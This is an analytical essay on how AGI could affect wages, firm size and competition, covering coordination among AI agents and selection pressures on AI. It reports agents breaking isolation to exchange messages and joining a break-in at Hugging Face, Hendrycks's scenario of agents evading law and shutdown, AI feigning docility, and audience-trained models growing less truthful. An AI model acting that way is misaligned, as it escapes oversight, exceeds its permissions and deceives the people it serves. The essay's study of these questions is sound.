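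The difficulty of making chips does little to protect human workers if each AI worker needs fewer of them. Smith cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a reason to expect that chips will remain hard to make. Thompson and colleagues add that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

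Another reply is that useful tasks may multiply as fast as compute. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, argues that people become redundant, as horses did, only if three conditions all hold: AI can work without a human, there is more compute than there are tasks for it, and creating new tasks costs too much. Creating a task means turning a messy need into a job that someone can specify, check and pay for. Suppose solving a problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80 per cent of the problems it is given, so each prepared problem is worth $80 on average. If preparing each one costs $30, firms keep preparing more until compute is scarce and rents for the remaining $50. If it costs $90, they stop, compute earns nothing, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. Garicano's example of AI that still needs people is radiology, where demand and pay are at record levels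 years after programs beat radiologists on some tests.

But firms can create compute as well as tasks. If compute rents for $50 and costs $5 to supply, investors will keep adding it. With new tasks also cheap to create, nothing in the model stops the expansion, which is the explosion Byrnes describes. Restrepo denies that AGI must cause runaway growth, because output in his basic model grows only as fast as compute. However, he takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues rightly ask for models that explain it, since AI that can build chip factories could change how fast compute grows.

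The most useful reply comes from a commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss*, who notes that the goods people want will probably get cheaper too, so living standards depend on whether prices fall faster than wages. A worker on $2 an hour could live well if AI had made food, clothes and medicine almost free. Such a fall in price is plausible for anything AI can make more of, but least plausible for land and perhaps energy.

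### Bidding for the same land and energy

Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee about wages fails once land or energy is scarce. Workers who set up a zone without AI would need land for it. Suppose they farm land that yields $1,000 an acre and rents for $200. If a data-centre company offers to rent it for $5,000 an acre, they cannot afford to farm it, however skilled they are.

Restrepo offers the reassurance that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". The claim about income holds for people as a group, but individuals can still lose, because everyone owns their own labour while many people own no land. In the farming example, the tenant loses a living even though the landlord becomes rich.

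Rents need not rise. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which automation makes one good cheap while another, such as land, stays fixed in supply. Rent rises only if total spending on the cheap good falls. Suppose an economy has 100 units of general resources and puts 60 into automated goods. With equal tastes for land and everything else, land rent equals the remaining 40. If automation cuts spending on those goods to 30, rent rises to 70. But if lower prices lead people to buy so much more that they spend 80, rent falls to 20. The model leaves out data centres, whose demand for land would push rents up.

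Song shows that, in the model, the share of land each person uses is a weighted average of their share of land ownership and their share of other purchasing power. With equal weights, someone who owns an average plot but has almost no other wealth can still afford to use about half as much land as the average person, while someone with almost no land or other wealth can use almost none.

Markets have moved necessities away from poor people before. Smith notes that agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and that growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In both cases distant buyers outbid local people and didn't need to use force.

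Scarcity that keeps AI expensive is good for people only if the scarce input is something they don't need themselves. If chips are scarce for reasons specific to chip-making, people's work keeps its value and their food costs no more. But if AI is expensive because energy is scarce, people also have to pay more for energy.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that the whole population needs 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food and heating homes takes far more energy, but a vastly larger economy could easily supply it. Yudkowsky argues that being able to spare the energy does not give a superintelligence a reason to do so. If it captured the Sun's whole output, Earth's sunlight would be about the same fraction of that output as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it.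 Whether people get the energy depends on whether they own some, can tax those who do, or deal with AI that cares about them.

### Horses after the motor car

In *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (Marginal Revolution, 2012), Tyler Cowen asks where exactly the theory fails for horses and quotes a short history of the draught horse. Tractors and other engines reduced the need for draught horses, especially after the First World War in the United States and after the Second in Europe. Owners sold many of them for slaughter, and several breeds declined steeply.

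The theory did apply, in that horses were still relatively better at pulling things than at anything else, but their pulling was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Smith notes that calories became cheaper over the period, so feed was not the main problem. Horses also needed stables on urban land and people's time to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses. The same mechanism affects the tenant in the farming example.

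*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons why people should fare better than horses did. Engines were near-perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is not a perfect substitute for people. People, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive. People also own the AI, so they will spend part of the proceeds on things that other people make. The first two reasons describe the present well, but they assume that AI cannot do all the work that people do, which AGI by definition can. In Restrepo's model, extra compute also stops raising the productivity of human work. Ownership is the best of the three reasons because it does not depend on AI having any weakness.

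Many people own homes, pensions or shares, and could live on those assets if AI replaced their labour. Those who own nothing would depend on voting for transfers. In an economy a hundred times larger than today's, a 1 per cent tax would raise as much as the whole world now produces. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. Thompson and colleagues warn that extreme inequality could give the owners of AI overwhelming political power. Workers might then earn less than the full value of what they add to output, and might need transfers to live decently. Their votes would protect them only if the owners could not block those transfers.

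### Employment in 2026

Current AI cannot yet do everything these models assume, and the evidence on employment is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had disputed an earlier version of this finding, arguing that AI was not the most plausible explanation. The Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 firms between late February and early April 2026, and Genre and Parpais report that the firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence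 and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly.

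## Limits on the size of firms and whether AI shares them

The arguments about wages so far have treated the economy as one pool of work. But most people work for a particular firm, and someone who loses a job needs other firms to apply to. It isn't obvious why there should be more than one firm. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace this puzzle to the economist Frank Knight, who observed in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. Joan Robinson and Ronald Coase answered soon afterwards that coordinating people gets harder as a firm grows.

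### Why firms stop growing

Imas and colleagues give three reasons for this. People have limited attention and memory, so a manager can follow only so many people's work. Much of what people know is hard to put into words, and some of it gets lost whenever work changes hands. Employees also have their own careers and aims, which diverge further from the firm's as it grows. For example, two people building and documenting a piece of software can both keep the whole design in mind and fix mismatches immediately. Twenty people in several subteams spend more time in meetings, misunderstand one another's work and start to pursue their own subteam's goals.

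The difficulties of running a large firm frustrate managers, but they protect customers and workers. Beyond some size, a firm gets less out of each employee as it grows, so smaller rivals can survive, and people who dislike one firm's prices or pay can go to another.

Hadfield and Koh think that the limits on firm size come from human nature and that AI may not share them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to train them not to shirk. Imas and colleagues add that copies of one model can hand over a whole codebase or a half-finished derivation without explaining it. The data that a firm's agents produce as they work can also improve every copy at once. Unit costs would then fall as output rises, which favours the largest firm.

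AI systems differ from people less than this suggests. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The philosopher Toby Ord points out in a forum comment that if ten agents had each done 900,000 tokens of thinking, they could not read one another's work in full, even if each could take in a million tokens. They would have to send summaries, as human colleagues do. AI staff may also be misaligned, so an employer cannot be sure that they have no aims of their own.

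### Competence and coordination

The model in *Organizing Intelligence* separates two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at the work itself, and raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In the paper's main example, a firm with *m* workers, competence *L* and average coordination *y* has

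output per worker = *L* × exp(1.75 × *m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the net cost of coordination, which keeps growing as long as *y* is below 1.

Adding a worker raises output per worker by a proportion 1.75/(1 + *m*)² through the division of labour and lowers it by (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*) through coordination. The firm is at its best size when the two are equal, which gives

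*m*\* = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

If *y* is 0.75, then 1.75/0.25 is 7, and the best size is six workers. Competence does not appear in the formula, so doubling everyone's skill would double output without changing the size of firms. The table shows what happens as coordination approaches 1.

| Average coordination | Best size of firm | Output per worker at that size, if competence is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
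| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 5.75 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the best firm five times larger but adds only about 18 per cent to output per worker. Better coordination could therefore transform an industry's structure while barely raising measured productivity.

Imas and colleagues invented these numbers to make the example concrete, and they call the formula a little "ad hoc". Their general result needs only weaker assumptions. If AI is below the threshold, each firm's share of the market shrinks toward zero as the market grows. If AI is above it, almost all production ends up in firms as large as the market as the market grows.

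### An economy of fourteen people

The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Coordinators score 1 at both, but their coordination is 0.97, compared with 0.75 for everyone else. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, which penalises weakness in either. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8.

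A firm of three coders and three writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. Each member produces 13.8 units, compared with 5.0 in a firm of six coders. The coders' pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13, although they are no better at coding. Coordinators would do worst on any individual test and earn 0.70 working alone, but they earn 2.41 in a team because they make everyone else more productive.

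Suppose firms can also run copies of an AI for 1 unit each. The AI has the average person's competence and coordination, 1.69 and 0.78. The best firm made up of these copies has about seven, which produce 4.9 units each. The human specialists produce far more, because more copies of the same AI can't fill a gap in its skills. Even an AI that scored 4 at both tasks, with more than twice the competence of any single person, would produce less per head than the mixed human team if its copies coordinated as well as the team does.

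All fourteen people therefore keep their jobs, but at lower pay. The AI's extra output lowers the price of what everyone sells from 0.30 to about 0.20. Specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30.

The human advantage in this example depends heavily on assuming that only one type of AI exists. If developers sold one model with a coder's scores and another with a writer's, a firm could combine them and reach a competence of 5 without hiring anyone. Firms can already choose among many models, so complementary skills seem to protect people less in practice than in the example.

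### Four regimes

Imas and colleagues distinguish four regimes by whether AI beats the best person at every task and whether its coordination exceeds a threshold of 1. Minimal AGI meets neither condition. "Supercompetent" AI meets only the first, and "supercooperative" AI meets only the second. Superintelligence meets both and also coordinates better than any person.

The example has two markets. One is large enough to absorb everything a giant firm produces, and the other is a niche where demand runs out at 200 units. People who do not work get 0.25 from other sources.

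| Regime | AI's score at each task | AI's coordination | AI firms in the large market | Specialists employed, and their pay | Coordinators employed, and their pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 12 at 4.15 | 2 at 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | Many firms of about 7 copies | 12 at 2.90 | 2 at 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | Many firms of about 7 copies | 12 at 0.39 | 2 at 0.48 |
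| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant firm | 12 at 0.41 | About 1 at 0.25 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | One giant firm | 12 at 0.27 | None |

The supercompetent AI is seven times as skilled as minimal AGI, but its firms are no larger than minimal AGI's. The supercooperative AI has average skill, yet a single firm takes over the large market because each copy produces more as the firm grows. A benchmark that tests one AI at a time would not reveal this difference. Coordinators gain relative to specialists when AI is skilled but poor at teamwork, and they are the first to lose their jobs once AI learns to coordinate.

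Every specialist stays employed in all the regimes. In the last two, they keep their jobs because the niche market is too small for an AI firm to benefit fully from its size. Under superintelligence, however, they earn only 0.02 more than they would get without working. As in Restrepo's model, the cost of compute caps their pay. Imas and colleagues stress that this case describes AI just past the threshold of superintelligence, and they do not examine what happens to employment if AI improves further.

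### Gradual and sudden loss of work

To study how people lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise the income available outside work from 0.25 to 1, which is also the cost of running an AI copy. They fix the AI's score at 4 for both tasks and raise its coordination from 0.80 to 1.04. At 0.80, all twelve specialists have jobs and earn about 1.14. Near 0.85, an AI firm of about eleven copies produces 13.8 units per copy, the same as each member of a six-person human team. Above that level of coordination, human-only firms cannot compete because nobody will work for less than a copy costs. Those firms disappear, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero.

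This happens well before coordination reaches 1, because the AI only has to coordinate somewhat better than the specialists do. So in the model, people can lose their work without a giant firm appearing.

The drop is so abrupt partly because the specialists have equally productive teams and the same minimum acceptable pay. When the alternative to work was worth only 0.25, they accepted lower pay and stayed employed. A minimum wage, a welfare benefit or the cost of living could therefore turn a fall in pay into job losses. Real workers differ in skill, location and the pay they will accept, which would probably spread the losses over a longer period.

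People can also lose work gradually within firms that employ both humans and AI. In a second example, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its score at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. At the start, AI has already driven out the human-only firms, and more than seven of the twelve specialists are out of work. One mixed firm of eleven employs the other 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker). The firm employs 2.39 when the AI's score reaches 3.15 and none by about 3.30. Employment falls smoothly, but it reaches zero after only a 10 per cent improvement in the AI's skill.

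People will lose jobs gradually if mixing people and AI in the same firm is profitable, and perhaps suddenly if it isn't. If each is good at what the other does badly, firms do best with a mixture and adjust the proportions gradually. But if AI is both more skilled and better at coordinating, adding people to an AI firm lowers its average skill and stops it from benefiting from a larger size. People and AI then work in separate firms, and the human firms survive only until AI firms can undercut them. An economy can move from the first situation to the second as AI improves, so unemployment might rise slowly for a while and then jump. The modest effects on employment up to 2026 therefore do not show that later effects will be modest.

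Imas and colleagues see early signs of both patterns. They cite research finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than comparable firms of the same age. After generative AI arrived, jobs and earnings fell on online freelance platforms, where people mostly work alone and coordination matters least.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), like *Organizing Intelligence*, predicts that human teams will shrink before any giant firm appears. It assumes that more capable agents let each person produce more work, which colleagues then have to integrate. In its model, the best human team shrinks from 100 people to 18 when agents go from absent to ten times as productive as a person working without AI.

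### How well groups of AI agents coordinated in 2026

In 2026, AI agents were still some way from the threshold for supercooperative AI, above which doubling the number of agents more than doubles output. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord that a team's output grows in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents would multiply output by only 1.4 to 1.6. They caution that the estimate ignores speed, which is one of the main reasons to use a team.

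Whether teams of AI agents help depends largely on the task. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, compared 180 arrangements of agents and found that teams did much better on tasks they could split into parallel parts and worse on tasks where each step depended on the last. Teams also use more compute, which can make them look better than they are. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a test of four models on multi-step reasoning problems, in which a single agent almost always matched or beat five kinds of team given the same compute. Teams may still help when one agent would have to keep track of a very long text.

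Several experiments found something like the model's best size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that efficiency per agent rose and then fell as coordination overhead grew. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance also peaked and then declined, while token use rose with the square of the number of agents. In *AgentFugue* (2026), where copies of one agent shared their findings, the quality of each copy's work stopped improving at about five copies. These peaks are rough guides at best. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) fits similar curves to one developer's results but warns against extrapolating from them, because the results cover only three team sizes.

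Hadfield and Koh worry that the errors of identical copies of an AI system will not cancel out across an economy as the varied errors of people often do. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes measuring this problem by estimating how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. For some teams, that number reaches a limit, after which another agent adds no independent evidence.

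Better organisation can raise these limits. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blame poor results on three problems that human managers would recognise: each agent has too much to read, useful findings get lost among poor ones, and one failed agent can hold up the rest. They replaced direct messages with a searchable store of findings, which ranks each entry partly by how often other agents have built on it. An agent sees only a few results per search, however large the group.

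One of their tests asked agents to find contradictions that the researchers had planted in software manuals. A single agent found 10.6 per cent of them and eight agents found 57.5 per cent. Results on some tasks kept improving up to 128 agents, though on a bug-fixing test the gains stopped at eight. Even in the best of these results, eight times as many agents scored a little over five times as high. However, scores capped at 100 per cent are poorly suited to detecting output that grows faster than the team.

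Developers can also train agents to coordinate. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work as a small company. A chief executive could hire up to eight specialists, and every copy received the same reward for the group's result. As training went on, the agents reviewed one another's work more often and gave lead roles to more agents when building software. The full company beat a single agent on 12 of 16 tests, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. Its score on difficult mathematical proofs rose from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent, but it did no better at coding. On most of the tests, the same set-up lowered the scores of two models that had not been trained for it.

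Most of the company's advantage came from using more tokens. A single agent allowed as many tokens achieved about four-fifths of the gain but took roughly three times as long. The company's speed is still useful to a business in a hurry, and human organisations struggle to get the same speedup because adding people to a late project often delays it further.

The largest groups of agents are already much bigger than these. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Imas and colleagues cite, attributes less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to what single agents can do over long periods. In training, agents easily end up working separately instead of dividing up the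 task. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that a large group of agents at the software company Cursor built a web browser from scratch, but that the browser fell far short of polished software.

Agents have also coordinated when nobody wanted them to. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software packages and used it to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs about how they would be graded and did not simply do their assigned tasks. It was a failure from the employer's side, but hundreds of agents did organise themselves without a manager. This suggests that developers may find it easier to get large groups of AI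 agents to act together than to choose what those groups do.

### Competition with a giant firm

Imas and colleagues present their results as scenarios, not forecasts. They expect that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably stop one firm from absorbing a whole market. In their model, firms can also run any number of copies at the same cost per copy, whereas a very large real firm would push up the price of chips and electricity as it grew.

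The model's assumptions about how a giant firm would behave are more optimistic. Everyone in the model respects property and contracts, so a firm can get labour and compute only by paying for them. Every market also stays competitive, even if a single firm supplies it. Firms only break even, because if they made a profit, an outsider could offer customers and workers a better deal and replace the entire industry.

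That threat is believable when the best firm has six workers, since a challenger needs only six of its own. It is much less believable once AI coordination exceeds 1. A small challenger would then produce less per copy than the giant and could not match its prices, so it would have to start at a similar size. That would take an enormous amount of compute, much of which the giant might already own.

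## Market prices and natural selection among machines

Suppose no giant firm appears, and every market has many small firms that have to accept the going price. Many economists would expect such competition to keep AI useful to people, whatever the aims of the systems or their makers. Economists have stated this expectation precisely as a theorem, but AI may not meet the theorem's conditions.

### What the First Welfare Theorem promises

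According to the First Welfare Theorem, any competitive equilibrium is efficient. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every market clears and no firm can gain by changing what it does. It is efficient if no other use of the same resources would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem applies when everyone takes prices as given, everything people care about has a market (so there is no unpriced pollution, for instance), and buyers know what they are buying.

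To prove this, suppose another arrangement would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, that person cannot afford the better bundle of goods, or they would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their present one, as long as people always want a little more of something. The goods in the new arrangement are therefore worth more in total than what the economy makes now. Some firm could then raise its profit by changing its production, which is impossible in equilibrium.

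The proof doesn't require anyone to be kind. A baker who cares only about money still bakes the bread that people will pay for. The proof is the formal basis for the belief that competition leads selfish people to serve others. If competition has this effect on selfish bakers, it might have the same effect on misaligned machines.

Even where it holds, the theorem guarantees only efficiency, which is less than its name suggests. An economy in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves can be efficient, because feeding the others would leave the owner with less. The theorem therefore doesn't protect a worker who owns nothing and whose labour has become nearly worthless. It does rule out waste, such as an economy that uses its resources to make things no person wants.

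### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition among companies and militaries to produce selfish AI even if nobody wants it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA. Web browsers meet them, since Chrome spread, rivals copied it and Internet Explorer died out. AI systems meet them too, because developers build many kinds, base new ones on old ones and copy the successful ones most.

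Hendrycks then argues that competition tends to spread AI agents with looser limits. Companies will give agents goals along with limits such as "don't break the law", and a less responsible company may relax this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything a law-abiding agent can, plus some profitable things that are illegal, so it tends to earn more. Other companies copy it or lose business. Meanwhile, companies that have gone months without having to correct an agent stop checking its work, and then give it bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Agents that are awkward to switch off, or good at seeming useful, stay in service longer. Eventually AI systems design their successors, in generations that might last only minutes, and people lose influence over what later systems are like.

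Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He accepts that some developers will build considerate AI but expects less considerate AI to outcompete it.

Web browsers met Lewontin's conditions without threatening anyone, so those conditions give this argument little support. The argument depends much more on whether weaker limits on AI systems are still profitable after fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Hendrycks gives reasons to think they are, but he does not calculate the profit.

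In April 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* carried Tyler Cowen's complaint that someone who puts the probability of doom above 80 per cent had not built an actual model, even though evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. Cowen wants any such model to allow for people spreading the AI systems they like, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wants it to include contracts that reward AI systems for good results, like those employers use for staff they cannot watch all the time. If AI systems shirked completely despite such contracts, people might stop investing in them.

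### Machines that make machines

The abstract of an early version of such a model appeared on Cowen's blog six months later. The January 2024 version, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes, adds self-copying software to an otherwise standard market economy. Each firm runs one machine, buys electricity for it and sells what it makes. The machine's software puts the first *h* units of output into new machines, which carry the same software, and the rest into goods for people. Machines wear out after one round of production, so a machine with *h* = 1 exactly replaces itself.

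The assumptions favor people. People own the firms and the electricity and can unplug any machine, and no machine lies, steals or fights.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the electricity supply is fixed and *H* million machines make 9*H*/(1 + *H*) million units of output. Two million machines then make 6 million units, of which 2 million replace the old machines and 4 million go to people, the most they can get. Four million machines would make 7.2 million units, but 4 million of those would be replacements, leaving 3.2 million for people. With eight million machines, all the output would go into replacing them, leaving nothing for people.

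In the best case, each machine makes one new machine and 2 units of goods. If a machine and a unit of goods each sell for 1, the firm takes in 3 per machine. It pays 1 for the machine and 2 for electricity, so it breaks even.

Suppose an error changes the software in a few machines so that *h* is 1.5. If buyers can read software perfectly, the altered machines have their own price, which can fall to zero. A firm running one would then pay 2 for electricity, earn 1.5 from goods and get nothing for the new machines it makes, so it does better to leave the machine unplugged. The altered software dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these can keep the efficient outcome stable. Transparency makes this possible but does not guarantee it. If altered machines also sold for 1, firms would break even on them and keep them running, and the machines would multiply.

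If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. Altered machines make 1.5 copies each while ordinary ones make one, so the altered machines take over. The only stable outcome is then the one in which people get no goods.

### Why small deviations escape the market

Most real buyers cannot read a machine's software, but they can look at how it has performed. In the model, they see how many new machines the seller's machine made, with a random error of at most *a* in either direction. Ely and Szentes prove that, however small *a* is, the only stable outcome still leaves people with no consumption. Even very accurate readings therefore work much less well than perfect transparency.

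The reason is that small deviations are profitable but very unlikely to be detected. An ordinary machine makes one copy, and buyers treat any reading between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a* as normal. They can detect a machine that makes slightly more than one copy only when the error is close to its maximum, and Ely and Szentes assume that errors become vanishingly rare near the maximum.

In the worst case for an altered machine, the market destroys all its copies whenever its reading is out of range. The number of surviving copies is then, on average,

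*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is less than *x*. For an ordinary machine this equals 1. As *h* rises just above 1, the extra copies increase in proportion, while the probability of detection at first barely moves. In mathematical terms, the gain is of first order and the penalty of second order.

The table uses invented numbers. The maximum error is 0.1, and the likelihood falls steadily from its peak at zero error to zero at the maximum error. If the number of excess copies halves, the chance of detection falls to a quarter of what it was.

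| Copies made per machine | Chance that the reading is out of range | Average surviving copies, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

The market eliminates machines that make 1.05 copies of themselves but not those that make 1.01. The machines that make 1.01 copies outgrow ordinary machines by only half a per cent per generation, but this advantage compounds.

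How much this matters depends on how long a generation lasts. At half a per cent per generation, altered machines that start at one for every million ordinary ones would take about 2,800 generations to become as numerous. That is 2,800 years if each generation lasts a year, but less than eight years if it lasts a day. Readings ten times as accurate would slow the fastest-growing deviation in this example about a hundredfold, so catching up would take roughly 276,000 generations. Ely and Szentes show which outcomes can last but do not model how quickly an economy moves from one to another. Better monitoring could therefore delay such a move by centuries, and their theorem would still hold. But if generations lasted only a minute, as Hendrycks thinks possible, even 276,000 of them would pass in about six months.

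### What the result assumes

The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely. A machine making 1.01 copies would then have a 5 per cent chance of an out-of-range reading. In the worst case, an average of only 0.96 copies would survive, so the efficient outcome could last. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the likelihood of an error changes smoothly, even at the edges of the distribution. The assumption is reasonable because most real measurement errors tail off, but the theorem does not cover every kind of opacity.

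Buyers in the model also act only on readings that no ordinary machine could produce. This makes sense for each buyer, because almost every machine with a high but normal reading is fine. A regulator could be stricter and recall new machines on mere suspicion. In the example from the table, scrapping the copies made by any machine with a reading above 1.08 would destroy 2 per cent of the copies from ordinary machines and 4.5 per cent of those from altered machines that make 1.01 copies. That difference is larger than the altered machines' 1 per cent advantage in copying, so they would decline. No single firm would do this voluntarily, because it would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefit. The model is therefore a strong argument against relying on prices alone, but a weaker one against combining them with inspection and recalls.

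Errors also have to pass from each machine to its copies. A software company can prevent copying errors fairly easily by checking that each copy matches the original bit for bit, which it can do without understanding the software. This check cannot catch errors in new versions, because they are supposed to differ from the old ones. A developer who cannot read the software may not notice that an improvement came with a slight bias towards self-promotion. Ely and Szentes point out that developers already use AI to train AI, which is a less literal form of machines making machines.

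The model's readings are inaccurate, but the software can't affect them. If it could, versions that appeared modest would spread fastest, and people would be worse off than in the model.

However, people in the model are very passive. In the bad outcome, electricity is free because nobody can profit from using it, yet its owners keep supplying it to machines that make nothing for them. No single owner would gain by withholding a small share, but a government could ration electricity to machines as soon as it saw consumption falling, if it could still unplug them.

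The model meets only part of Cowen's request. Prices reflect what people like, but contracts have no role because the software follows a fixed rule and cannot respond to rewards. Ely and Szentes expect that more flexible software would only have more ways to invade. Cowen hopes it would also respond to good incentives, but the model cannot test that.

### Breeding AI like domestic animals

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) argues that the difference between natural selection and breeding, in which people choose which animals reproduce, undermines Hendrycks's conclusion. Lewontin's three conditions apply to both. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding, which satisfies the conditions but produces the opposite of selfishness. GPT-5 came from developers' decisions, not from GPT-4 competing with other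 models in the wild. AI is domesticated in the same sense as dogs as long as people control which systems developers build, copy and release.

Competition can also select for safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards. Regulators helped in both industries. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate because it has far more uses, and so can fail in more ways, and because engineers do not understand its inner workings. But they note that breeders were successful for most of history without knowing about genes.

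This reply is not entirely reassuring, because those breeders could select only for what they could observe. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. In Ely and Szentes's model, too, people deliberately choose every machine for their own profit and still end up with nothing. Intelligent selection is therefore not enough if the selectors cannot see small differences. A breeder has one advantage over that market, because being responsible for the whole herd is a reason to cull an animal on suspicion, as the regulator would in the recall example.

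An AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an AI that was already selfish would do this. For natural selection to have made it selfish, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers acting effectively against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. Ely and Szentes offer a possible reason, because each deviation in their model is too small for the market to correct.

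Boudry and Friederich think "domesticated" AI could still be dangerous, because armies might breed it for lethality as some people breed dogs to attack. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI could gravely endanger human societies if it "goes feral", meaning that it copies itself without human supervision and competes for money and computing time.

Boudry returned to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), responding to a paper in which the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels announce an era of "evolvable AI" that might bring a major transition in evolution. Only seven or eight such transitions have occurred in nearly 4 billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). Hendrycks and his critics agree fairly closely about what unsupervised reproduction would do, but they disagree about whether competition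 will lead people to give up control of it. Control can also erode without anyone deciding to give it up. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates.

### Competition for customers and votes

Researchers can already test one part of Hendrycks's argument, whether selecting AI for success with an audience makes it less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and another language model simulated 20 people who commented on them and chose one. The model then trained on the winning version and learned to predict the comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

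The table shows how often a separate model flagged problems in the messages before and after this training.

| Problem in the messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
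| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

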